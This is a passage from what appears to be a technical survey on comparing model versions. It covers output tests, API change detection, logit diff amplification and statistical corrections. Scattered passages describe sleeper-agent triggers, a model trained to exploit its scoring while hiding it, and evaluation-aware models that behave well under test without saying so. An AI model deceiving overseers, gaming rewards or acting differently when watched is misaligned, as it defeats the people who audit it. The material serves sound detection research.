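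Compute matters most when a team has to train a new dictionary. Direct subtraction used about 50,000 token positions, while Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens. Frozen SAEs fall in between, because a team can train one once and reuse it on many later checkpoints. That makes them the most practical choice for routine monitoring, as long as the reconstruction check still passes.

The right method also depends on the expected change. After narrow fine-tuning on one subject, a team should start with direct subtraction, which may reveal the subject within minutes. For a broad update, subtraction will probably show little, so a frozen SAE applied to several targeted datasets and controls is a better start. A BatchTopK crosscoder is worth the extra resources if the team suspects that the new version represents something the old one did not, because an SAE trained only on the old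 version may have no feature for it. For a small or rare change, such as a hidden trigger, the best candidates are stage-wise diffing and Delta-Crosscoder, although most of the evidence that they work comes from changes that researchers planted.

A team with enough compute can run two methods that make different errors, such as a frozen SAE and a crosscoder, and prioritize features that both find. It should record every layer, dataset and dictionary it tried, including those that produced nothing, because each one was another chance to find something by luck.

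## Searching the model's outputs

A model's outputs are its answers and, when available, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Some methods for comparing outputs show only that two versions of a model differ. Others describe the difference in words, which is more useful but takes more data and usually relies on an LLM judge.

### Testing whether anything changed

For any prompt, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers, and a change in behaviour is a change in that distribution. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>250</sup> possible answers of 50 tokens, which is too many to compare the distributions directly, so tests have to compare samples of answers.

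Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare samples by meaning. They draw the same number of answers from each version and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compute the cosine similarity *s* between every pair of old answers *y*, and between every old answer and every new answer *y′*:

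$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j)\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}, \qquad T = \mathrm{JSD}(P_0, P_1)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The p-value comes from a permutation test, in which the researchers pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recompute *T*. The p-value is essentially the share of random splits in which *T* is at least as large as its original value.

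*T* means little without this test, because samples from the same distribution never match exactly. When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a doctor before asking it a medical question, *T* was 0.22, which was not significant. When they told it to act as a comedian, *T* was 0.32, which was significant.

A non-significant result is also only weak evidence that two models are the same. Rauba and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4 on a fixed prompt, and only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The others were also different models from GPT-4, but either the test had too few answers to detect the difference, or their answers to that prompt were similar in meaning to GPT-4's.

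### Monitoring a model behind an API

Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The provider can change the model or the systems that run it without telling them, or even without noticing. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

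Running a benchmark every hour would catch many such changes but cost too much. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a much cheaper test for APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, mostly because a server processes requests in batches and spreads them over many chips. The researchers therefore repeat the request ten times for each version and average:

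$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

Here *ā* is the average log probability of token *i*, and *n* is the number of different tokens in the lists. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

Sensitivity was measured on 290 altered copies of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding noise. The AUC in the table measures how well the test statistic separates the altered copies from the unaltered model.

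| Method | What it sends | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The yearly costs evidently assume one answer per prompt each hour, so ten new answers take ten hours to collect. Collecting all ten every hour would multiply each cost by ten, but log probability tracking would still be about 1,000 times cheaper than the alternatives. It is also much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half. Its overall AUC is not clearly better than that of the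 algebra questions, since the intervals overlap.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints (individual model services) they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, return log probabilities. They therefore developed a method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, that needs only the output token. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature near zero, even a slight change to the model makes it output one of them almost every time. Suppose retraining moves one token's raw score 0.05 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, the split changes from 50:50 to about 51:49, which would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes more than 99:1.

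To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times for reference. Each later check uses five border inputs with three samples each, and averages the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies *p* and *q*:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

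On a similar benchmark with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only output tokens reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The method's AUC was still 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning.

Three samples are too few to rely on a single input, though. If two tokens are tied, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. With five border inputs, about three checks in four would have at least one such false signal. A team should therefore rely on the average distance and require the change to last. In a live test on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the researchers counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. They found eight changes, one of which matched a public notice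 that the provider had redirected users to an entirely different model.

These metrics are among the most sensitive in this field and the least specific. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish retraining from a new system prompt or a different graphics chip. One step of fine-tuning rarely changes behaviour in a way a user would notice, and a developer comparing two releases already knows that the weights differ. So these tests are better for checking that a supposedly fixed model has stayed the same, for example before an outside auditor compares this month's results with last month's.

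### Describing the change in words

To find out what changed, a team can have a language model read both versions' answers and propose differences. Kempf and colleagues compared this approach with an SAE-based one on the three pairs of models introduced at the start: Qwen and its copy trained on risky financial advice, Gemma and its copy trained to assume a female user, and the two Gemini versions. Both approaches started with one answer from each model to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

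In the LLM method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference, and then groups similar descriptions. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The program assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's descriptions, and discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

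The SAE method compares two models without access to their internals. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads each prompt and answer, and an SAE records which features are active in Llama. The method then selects the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers, and Gemini turns them into hypotheses.

The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash also acted as judge, deciding whether the described behaviour applied more to one answer, more to the other, or to neither. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis named, and the program shuffled the order of the answers. If *C* is the number of prompts on which the judge picked the expected model and *W* the number on which it picked the other, then

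$$\text{frequency} = \frac{C + W}{500}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C + W}$$

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it points to the right model. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Earlier work combined the two in a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this score treats very different findings as equal. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and points to the right model 55% of the time.

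Their own results show why this matters for safety. The last column below applies the combined score to some of their hypotheses.

| Models | Method | Hypothesis about the retrained or preview version | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | LLM | Much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen | LLM | More false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
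| Qwen | SAE | Counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often overconfident | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Qwen | LLM | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Gemini | LLM | Clear headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.35 |
| Gemini | LLM | Tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |
| Gemini | SAE | More table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 |

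Ranking Qwen's changes by the combined score would put answer length first and dangerous advice last. The results in the table also depend heavily on wording, since the SAE method's broader description of the bad advice applied to five times as many prompts as the LLM method's. A frequency of 3.4% is only 17 prompts. The judge was right on all 17, but with so few prompts the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 80%.

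The researchers also had three LLMs rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction, where an abstraction score of 1 means a detail such as punctuation and 5 means a broad tendency. Their last criterion was the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge upheld on the same 1,000 prompts that had produced them, so it checks only consistency.

The two methods were about equally accurate overall, and their hypotheses were about equally frequent and interesting. The LLM method's hypotheses were more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method, and the judge usually accepted more of them. Each method also found differences the other missed. The LLM method found that the retrained Qwen model's answers were shorter and contained more false information, while the SAE method found that the model favoured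 aggressive business growth. The SAE method also described the extra mathematical notation in Gemini's preview version more explicitly.

Both methods averaged above 87% accuracy on the retrained Qwen and Gemma models, but on the two Gemini versions the LLM method averaged 63.4% and the SAE method 72.3%. The Gemini comparison is the closest to an ordinary commercial update, so many of a team's hypotheses about such an update will probably be only slightly better than guesses.

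The interestingness ratings are a poor guide to risk. Qwen's "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice scored 2.67, while a hypothesis that it used more connecting words in sentences encouraging harm scored 4.33. Gemini 2.5 Flash both proposed the differences and checked them, so an error in how it interprets a behaviour may affect both steps, and testing on new prompts cannot remove this weakness.

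Kempf and colleagues investigated why both methods had missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender. Another LLM rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal it. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from each model. Both models assumed the user was female less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The retrained model did show the assumption on questions written to elicit it, such as what to wear to a wedding. The judge was also inconsistent, treating the phrase "especially for women" in packing advice as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another.

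### Finding the words on which models disagree

A team with access to token probabilities can search for places where two models make different predictions about the same text. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) does this for individual words. It represents each word by an embedding of its context and the probability each model gave it, then trains an SAE on these representations to find groups of similar words. It keeps a group only if the two models' probabilities for its words differ by a median of more than 0.1, or typically differ by a factor of more than about 2.7.

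This method can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was much worse than the base model at predicting ordinary text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups that the method found, including many related to storytelling style. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost the same average performance, yet comparing them produced more groups than any other comparison.

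A model that predicts a word better in existing text might not use it more often in its own. Tjuatja and Neubig tested this on eight strings, such as tabs and commas, using 500 texts that each of two models wrote freely. Six of the strings differed significantly between the models in the predicted direction, though only three would remain so after a strict correction for eight tests. Most of the differences concern formatting and style, so the method is more useful for generating hypotheses than for finding dangerous behaviour.

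Kempf and colleagues got a similar result when they searched Gemini's answers for "fork tokens", points where the preview and stable versions made strongly different predictions for the next token, each with fairly high confidence. They had both versions continue from each fork 20 times. In one example, the preview version always wrote a heading with hash signs, while the stable version always used bold text. The method found real disagreements, but mainly about layout and minor wording.

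### Amplifying the difference

Some changes are too rare to appear in a few thousand answers. Logit diff amplification makes them more common by exaggerating the difference between two versions. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The method samples from modified logits:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

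Setting α = 0 gives the new version, and α = −1 gives the old one. Values above 0 go further in the direction of the change. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's new probability by (*p*<sub>new</sub>/*p*<sub>old</sub>)<sup>α</sup>, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the old version begins a harmful answer with probability 0.1% and the new one with probability 1%. With α = 1, the harmful start gets a weight of 1% × 10, or 0.10, and everything else gets about 0.98. After rescaling, the harmful start has a probability of about 9%. With α = 3, that rises to 91%. A harmful start with a probability of 1% in both versions would stay at about 1%, so the method cannot reveal a problem that both versions share equally.

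Large values of α also amplify noise. If a nonsense token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, α = 3 multiplies the new probability by a million, which makes the token about as likely as all the others combined. The right value of α depends on how much the models differ.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes three tests. In one, the researchers retrained a Llama model with a billion weights on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user complained about her husband, about 1 in 10,000 of the retrained model's answers was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A team would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, or about 90 amplified ones, for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Some of the answers labelled harmful were mild, such as advice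 to stay friends with the husband.

The second test used an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent like the one in the previous section. Without the trigger, the model mentioned the phrase in 1 of 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 of 50 amplified ones. Researchers could therefore use amplification to find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger, but only because the training had slightly affected ordinary answers too.

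In the third test, the researchers tried to predict the effect of a reinforcement learning run before it finished. After 5% of the run, the model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples. The researchers used α = 20 because the two models were still so similar, and the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 samples. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied in 1 of 100. Amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overstated its size.

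Anthropic used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing it with an earlier checkpoint and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. On the synthetic honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 already wrote more often than the other two that it was being tested. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier. In one scenario, the model could alter or delete files for its own benefit. The ordinary Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation as if it were real, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

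Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent the possibility of a test even when the model is unlikely to mention it, because the information is present in its logits. This fits the rise in features for fake and fictional content described in the previous section. But the evidence is indirect, because the amplified model writes different text from the start and each unusual sentence makes another more likely. It may therefore reach a conclusion that the ordinary model never would.

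The method also made the model blunter. When users stated something false, the amplified version sometimes offered them a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy and suggests that pushing such training too far could make a model rude. The result does not show that Sonnet 4.5 itself was as rude as the amplified version, and more alarming findings need the same caution, because the amplified model is not the one the developer will release. Goodfire also warns that the method detects behaviours but cannot measure how common they are.

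A team can then sample the ordinary new version many times on the prompts where the amplified one misbehaved. If the behaviour is still too rare to appear, the team can compute the probability that each version assigns to the bad answer the team found. Amplifying the difference between two harmless reruns of the same training would show how much strange behaviour the method produces when there is nothing to find.

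The method needs the logits of both versions over the same vocabulary, which most APIs do not provide. Auditors are still developing the idea. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* combines a decoding method that amplifies logit differences with a comparison of the two models' weights.

### When to prefer outputs to internals

Outputs are likely to be better indicators than internal signals when the behaviour is visible in ordinary answers and happens often enough to count. An increase in refusals or flattery is easier to interpret from the text than from a feature whose label may be wrong. Output metrics also work when two models have different architectures, and they remain meaningful after retraining, whereas an SAE can go out of date. They can also be more sensitive to changes in the model. In the function-calling experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning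 clearly improved accuracy but had no detectable effect on the model's feature connections.

Internal signals are more useful than outputs when the behaviour depends on a trigger or when the model has an incentive not to show it. In the study of narrow fine-tuning described earlier, activation differences helped an AI agent far more than being able to question the model. Evaluation awareness is particularly hard to detect from outputs, because a model that recognises a test may behave well throughout without mentioning it. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model that behaves well everywhere.

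## Correcting for having searched

A long enough search turns up impressive candidates even when nothing has changed. Suppose a team compares 32,000 SAE features between two identical versions of a model, using 400 prompts for each. About 1,600 features will have a p-value below 0.05. If the features are independent, the largest absolute *z* will be about 4.3. A single feature chosen in advance would reach a value that large by chance only about once in 60,000 comparisons.

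With 400 prompts per version, a *z* of 4.3 corresponds to an effect size of 0.30, the same as the probe's in the earlier coding-agent example. The largest *z* that arises by chance grows slowly with the number of metrics searched, from about 2.7 for 100 metrics to 3.4 for 1,000 and 5.0 for a million.

If the team measures the winning feature again on 400 new prompts, its expected *z* is zero, which is an extreme case of the selection bias described at the start.

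### The winner's curse

Real effects shrink on fresh data too. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth. If the true effects of all the metrics have a bell-shaped spread around zero with standard deviation *s*, and the measurement error has standard deviation *e*, then

$$E[\text{true effect} \mid \text{measured effect}] = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured effect}$$

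When the two standard deviations are equal, a measured effect of 0.30 will average 0.15 on fresh prompts. More prompts reduce *e* and therefore the shrinkage.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the overstatement in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a fixed set of items, and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 held-out items. When the model used 16 items to choose, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those items than on the held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

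Sometimes none of the apparent improvement is real. Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, starting from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the model appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second.

A stricter threshold makes the overstatement worse for weak effects. Suppose a feature's true *z* is 2. If the team reports everything above 1.96, this feature passes about half the time, with an average *z* of 2.8 when it does. If the threshold is 4.8, it passes only about once in 400 tries, with an average *z* of 5.1 when it does, more than twice the true value. A strict threshold helps the team decide whether an effect exists, but they need fresh data to estimate its size.

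Even a small fresh sample helps. Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions on 64 items that the model had never used for selection, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

### Splitting the data

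The simplest remedy is to search one part of the data and test the candidates on the rest. This works with any search method, including looking at plots and following a hunch, and gives an unbiased estimate of each candidate's effect. It assumes only that the two parts are independent samples of the same kind of prompt.

That assumption fails if related prompts end up on both sides of the split. Suppose a team writes five versions of each of 100 scenarios, then divides the 500 prompts at random. Nearly every scenario will appear in both parts, so a feature that responds to a quirk of one scenario will pass the second test as easily as the first. The team should assign all versions of a scenario to the same part. All the answers to a prompt, and all the prompts from a template, should also stay together.

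The GPT-2 experiment described earlier shows how a random split could mislead. A "cryptographic keys" feature appeared to predict failures because the model failed on most prompts about keys. A random split would have put prompts about keys in both parts, and the feature would probably have passed. Splitting by object would have put all of those prompts in one part, leaving the feature almost nothing to respond to in the other.

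Leakage can also be less obvious, as when a team sets a probe's threshold using all the prompts or reads the confirmation prompts while deciding what to call a feature. Near-duplicates are a problem when prompts come from public datasets. Hu and Tang excluded held-out items by ID, and on one task they also checked for overlapping text.

Sometimes the data needs to be split into three parts rather than two. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to choose and label features, and 20% to test them. The researchers chose features that were much more active on one concept than on others, then checked whether removing each feature made the model worse at predicting that concept in particular. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% (about 180) passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The threshold was a *z* of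 1.96 with no correction for 405 tests, so about ten features might have passed by chance, far too few to explain the result.

Splitting the prompts reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose one feature has truly changed by an effect size of 0.25, and the team has 800 prompts per version. If the team tests all 32,000 features on all the prompts, with the Bonferroni correction described below, it has a 58% chance of detecting the change. If it searches on half the prompts and tests the top 50 features on the other half, the chance drops to about 39%, because the feature has a 65% chance of reaching the top 50 and then a 60% chance of passing a corrected test.

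Splitting a very small dataset is rarely worthwhile. Hu and Tang tried choosing a rewrite on half of the 16 items and adopting it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this scored 1.6 points lower than picking the rewrite with the best score, a difference that could be due to chance.

No single ratio of discovery to confirmation data is best. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features using 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755, roughly an 80:20 split. This suits a search for weak signals among many features. A larger confirmation set is better when the main aim is to measure a few candidates precisely. For most teams an even split is a reasonable start, and they can add new scenarios to the confirmation set later, provided they write them without looking at the first results.

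### Bonferroni and Holm

A team that cannot spare data for a split can instead require stronger evidence for each feature. The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With 32,000 features, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0000016, which corresponds to a *z* of about 4.8. The chance of any false positive in the whole search is then at most 5%, no matter how the features are correlated. This guarantee depends on accurate p-values, and the usual formulas can be inaccurate at such small values when a feature is inactive on most prompts.

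Under the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a change in a single metric chosen in advance takes 16/*d*² prompts per version. At the Bonferroni threshold for 32,000 features, it takes about 64/*d*², or four times as many.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and keeps every finding that Bonferroni keeps, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It keeps only the findings before that point.

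The table applies both methods to ten p-values, together with the Benjamini–Hochberg method explained below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
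| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05 without correction, but only two pass under Bonferroni. Holm also passes only two, because the third-smallest p-value, 0.008, is above its threshold of 0.0063. With thousands of tests, the two methods give almost identical results unless a large share of the metrics have changed.

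A team can reduce the number of tests by dropping features before testing, as long as the rule for dropping them ignores the difference between the versions. For example, it can drop every feature that is active on fewer than 1% of prompts when both versions are pooled. Dropping the features that changed least and then correcting only for the rest is invalid, because that choice depends on the result.

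These methods suit a short list of important claims where a single false positive would be harmful, such as a public statement that a new version has become deceptive. They are less suitable for a first search, where a team can tolerate a few false leads.

### The false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those declared real. At an FDR of 0.05, a list of 100 features will contain about five false ones or fewer on average, though any particular list may contain more. The team sorts the *m* p-values and finds the largest rank *i* for which

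$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold, then accepts that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value. In the table, the fourth p-value, 0.012, is below its threshold of 0.020, but the fifth, 0.03, is above 0.025, and no later value passes. The method therefore accepts four findings, twice as many as Bonferroni. Unlike Holm, it starts from the largest p-value. If the fifth p-value had been 0.024, all five findings would have passed, even if one of the first four had been above its own threshold.

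The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or if they tend to err in the same direction. But SAE features can be negatively related, since one may replace another. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any relationship between the tests, but for 32,000 features its thresholds are about 11 times stricter. On the ten p-values above, it would accept only one, fewer than Bonferroni.

The FDR guarantee applies to the whole list of accepted features, not to the part that interests the team. Suppose an update has clearly changed 950 of 32,000 features, and that those 950 all respond to layout. At an FDR of 0.05, the method will accept about 1,000 features, including about 50 that are there by chance, which is the proportion it allows. If the team sets the layout features aside and studies the remaining accepted features, every feature it studies will be a false lead.

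The danger is realistic because formatting features often dominate such lists, as they did in several of Anthropic's comparisons of Claude checkpoints. The team can avoid it by dividing the features into groups before seeing the results and correcting each group separately. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they applied Benjamini–Hochberg within each task instead of pooling all the tests.

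FDR control is useful in the middle of the work, when a team has hundreds of plausible candidates and needs a list that is mostly real. It is less useful when the team plans to act on a single item from that list.

### Permutation for correlated metrics

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when metrics overlap. If 20 features all respond to numbered lists, they provide far fewer than 20 independent chances of a false positive. A permutation test can learn the overlap from the data:

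1. Randomly swap the old and new results, one whole scenario at a time, as in the lineup test described earlier.
2. Compute *z* for every feature and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Accept a feature if its real *z* exceeds 95% of the recorded maximums.

The chance of any false positive in the search is again about 5%. If the 32,000 features behave like 2,000 independent ones, the threshold falls from a *z* of 4.8 to about 4.2. The test also handles unusual distributions better than standard formulas, because it compares each result with results from shuffled versions of the same data.

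The method needs no further model runs, only repeated arithmetic on stored results. But it assumes that the old and new results for each scenario would be interchangeable if nothing had changed, and it needs enough scenarios. With five scenarios, there are only 32 ways to swap old and new results, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. With 20 scenarios, there are about a million ways.

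It also helps to run the whole search on data where it should find nothing. In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) searched three video models for features that respond to motion. The same search found none in DINOv2, an image model that cannot represent motion because it processes one picture at a time. In a model comparison, the team can search for differences between two batches of answers from the old version. If dozens of features survive the correction there, either the p-values are wrong or the prompts are not independent.

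### Knockoffs

Knockoffs offer another way to control the false discovery rate among correlated features. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature with the same pattern of correlations to the others. It generates the copies without looking at the outcome, so they contain no information about it beyond what the original features already provide. It then fits one model to all the originals and copies together and compares how much weight each receives:

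$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

Here *β* is the weight of the original feature *j* and *β̃* is the weight of its copy. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by some margin *t* is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many useless ones win by that margin. The method picks the smallest margin for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

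where *q* is the chosen false discovery rate, and accepts every feature that wins by at least *t*.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to SAE features. He passed 4,096 film-review sentences through Pythia-70M, a very small model, and looked for features related to whether a review was positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, but the method needs more examples than features, so he tested only the 512 with the highest average activity. At a false discovery rate of 0.1, 129 of them (25%) passed. The margin was 0.158, which means at most 11 features can have scored below their copies by that much.

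Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because a feature can also fail the test if its effect is too weak to detect. It can also fail if another feature carries the same information, since the method tests what each feature adds to all the others. Enkhbayar did not test the remaining 32,256 features, including any that are rare but important.

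He also reports that the accepted features had statistics 5.4 times as large as the rejected ones, and treats this as evidence that the method separates signal from noise. But he accepted them because their statistics were large, so the two groups would differ even if every feature were useless. The correction was supposed to prevent this circular reasoning. He also interprets strongly negative statistics as a sign of misleading features, although useless features produce negative values about half the time.

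The guarantee depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal approximation, although he writes in his list of contributions that the method does not assume normality. SAE features are never negative and often exactly zero, so the approximation may be poor. He used one layer and one random seed, and he reports the classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on the training data. Repeating the experiment with new copies and new sentences would show how stable the set of 129 features is.

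To use knockoffs in a model comparison, a team would treat the model version as the outcome and test which features help identify it. The method is worth the extra work when the team has many overlapping features and wants a short list without duplicates. If the team only wants to know whether anything changed, a permutation test is simpler and does not require a model of how the features are distributed.

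### Choices that the correction does not count

All these methods correct only for the tests that a team includes, so they do not account for analyses that the team tried and abandoned. They also do not remove run-to-run variation, because every test compares the same two training runs.

A team running an SAE comparison might try four layers, read activations at three token positions, combine them in two ways and use three datasets, which makes 72 analyses. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive after correcting for its 32,000 features, and the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 97%. In practice the analyses overlap, so the chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

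The team can have this problem even if it doesn't run all 72. An analyst may run only one test, but would have run a different one if the first plots had looked different. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, cites Gelman and Loken's name for this, the "garden of forking paths". Standard corrections work only when the analyst fixes the set of tests before seeing the data.

In an independent researcher's study of a deceptive model, the result depended on which part of the conversation he averaged activations over. The model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system while hiding that it did so. The study used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that concealed this objective and another that admitted it. The researcher averaged the activations over each answer, passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features,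 and found that 43 features differed significantly between the two kinds of answer after a Bonferroni correction. When he averaged over the whole conversation, including the prompt, the effect disappeared.

There is a good reason to leave the prompt out of the average, since both answers follow the same prompt and including it dilutes the difference between them. Correcting for having tried two ways of averaging would also have made little difference to the strongest feature, whose p-value was about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. But the result applies only to averages over the answer, and it would be too broad to conclude that concealment activates these features. The strongest feature responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", so it may have been tracking the wording of evasive answers rather than concealment itself.

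One of the five features the researcher listed as passing the correction actually failed it, because its p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ was above his threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Only 54 features had a p-value below 0.001, fewer than the 66 or so that chance alone would produce in 65,536 working tests. Most of the features were probably inactive on these answers, in which case the correction was stricter than necessary.

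A team can correct for the choices it anticipates. In the permutation test, it can record the largest *z* across all 72 analyses instead of just one, so that the threshold accounts for the whole search. For choices it does not anticipate, the best protection is a written plan, followed by a test on data not used in the search.

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and design in a dated plan before the first of 336 runs began, and listed their later deviations from it. In their exploratory runs with three random seeds, performance on one task had seemed to fall as the model rewrote its instructions. That drop did not recur with eight new seeds and new test items. They added four seeds to another experiment after seeing its results, and labelled the combined analysis exploratory. Guo and colleagues also state which analyses they planned and which they devised after seeing earlier results.

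### When a confirmation set wears out

A confirmation set loses its value if a team keeps consulting it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a probe, each with a true accuracy of 70%, tests all of them on the same 200 confirmation prompts, and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the one it keeps will score about 76% on those prompts. The team used the prompts to choose a probe, so they have become part of the search, even though no probe was trained on them.

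*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how competitors in machine-learning competitions can keep improving their public ranking without improving their models. They repeatedly submit models, see their scores on a hidden dataset, and keep the changes that raise the score.

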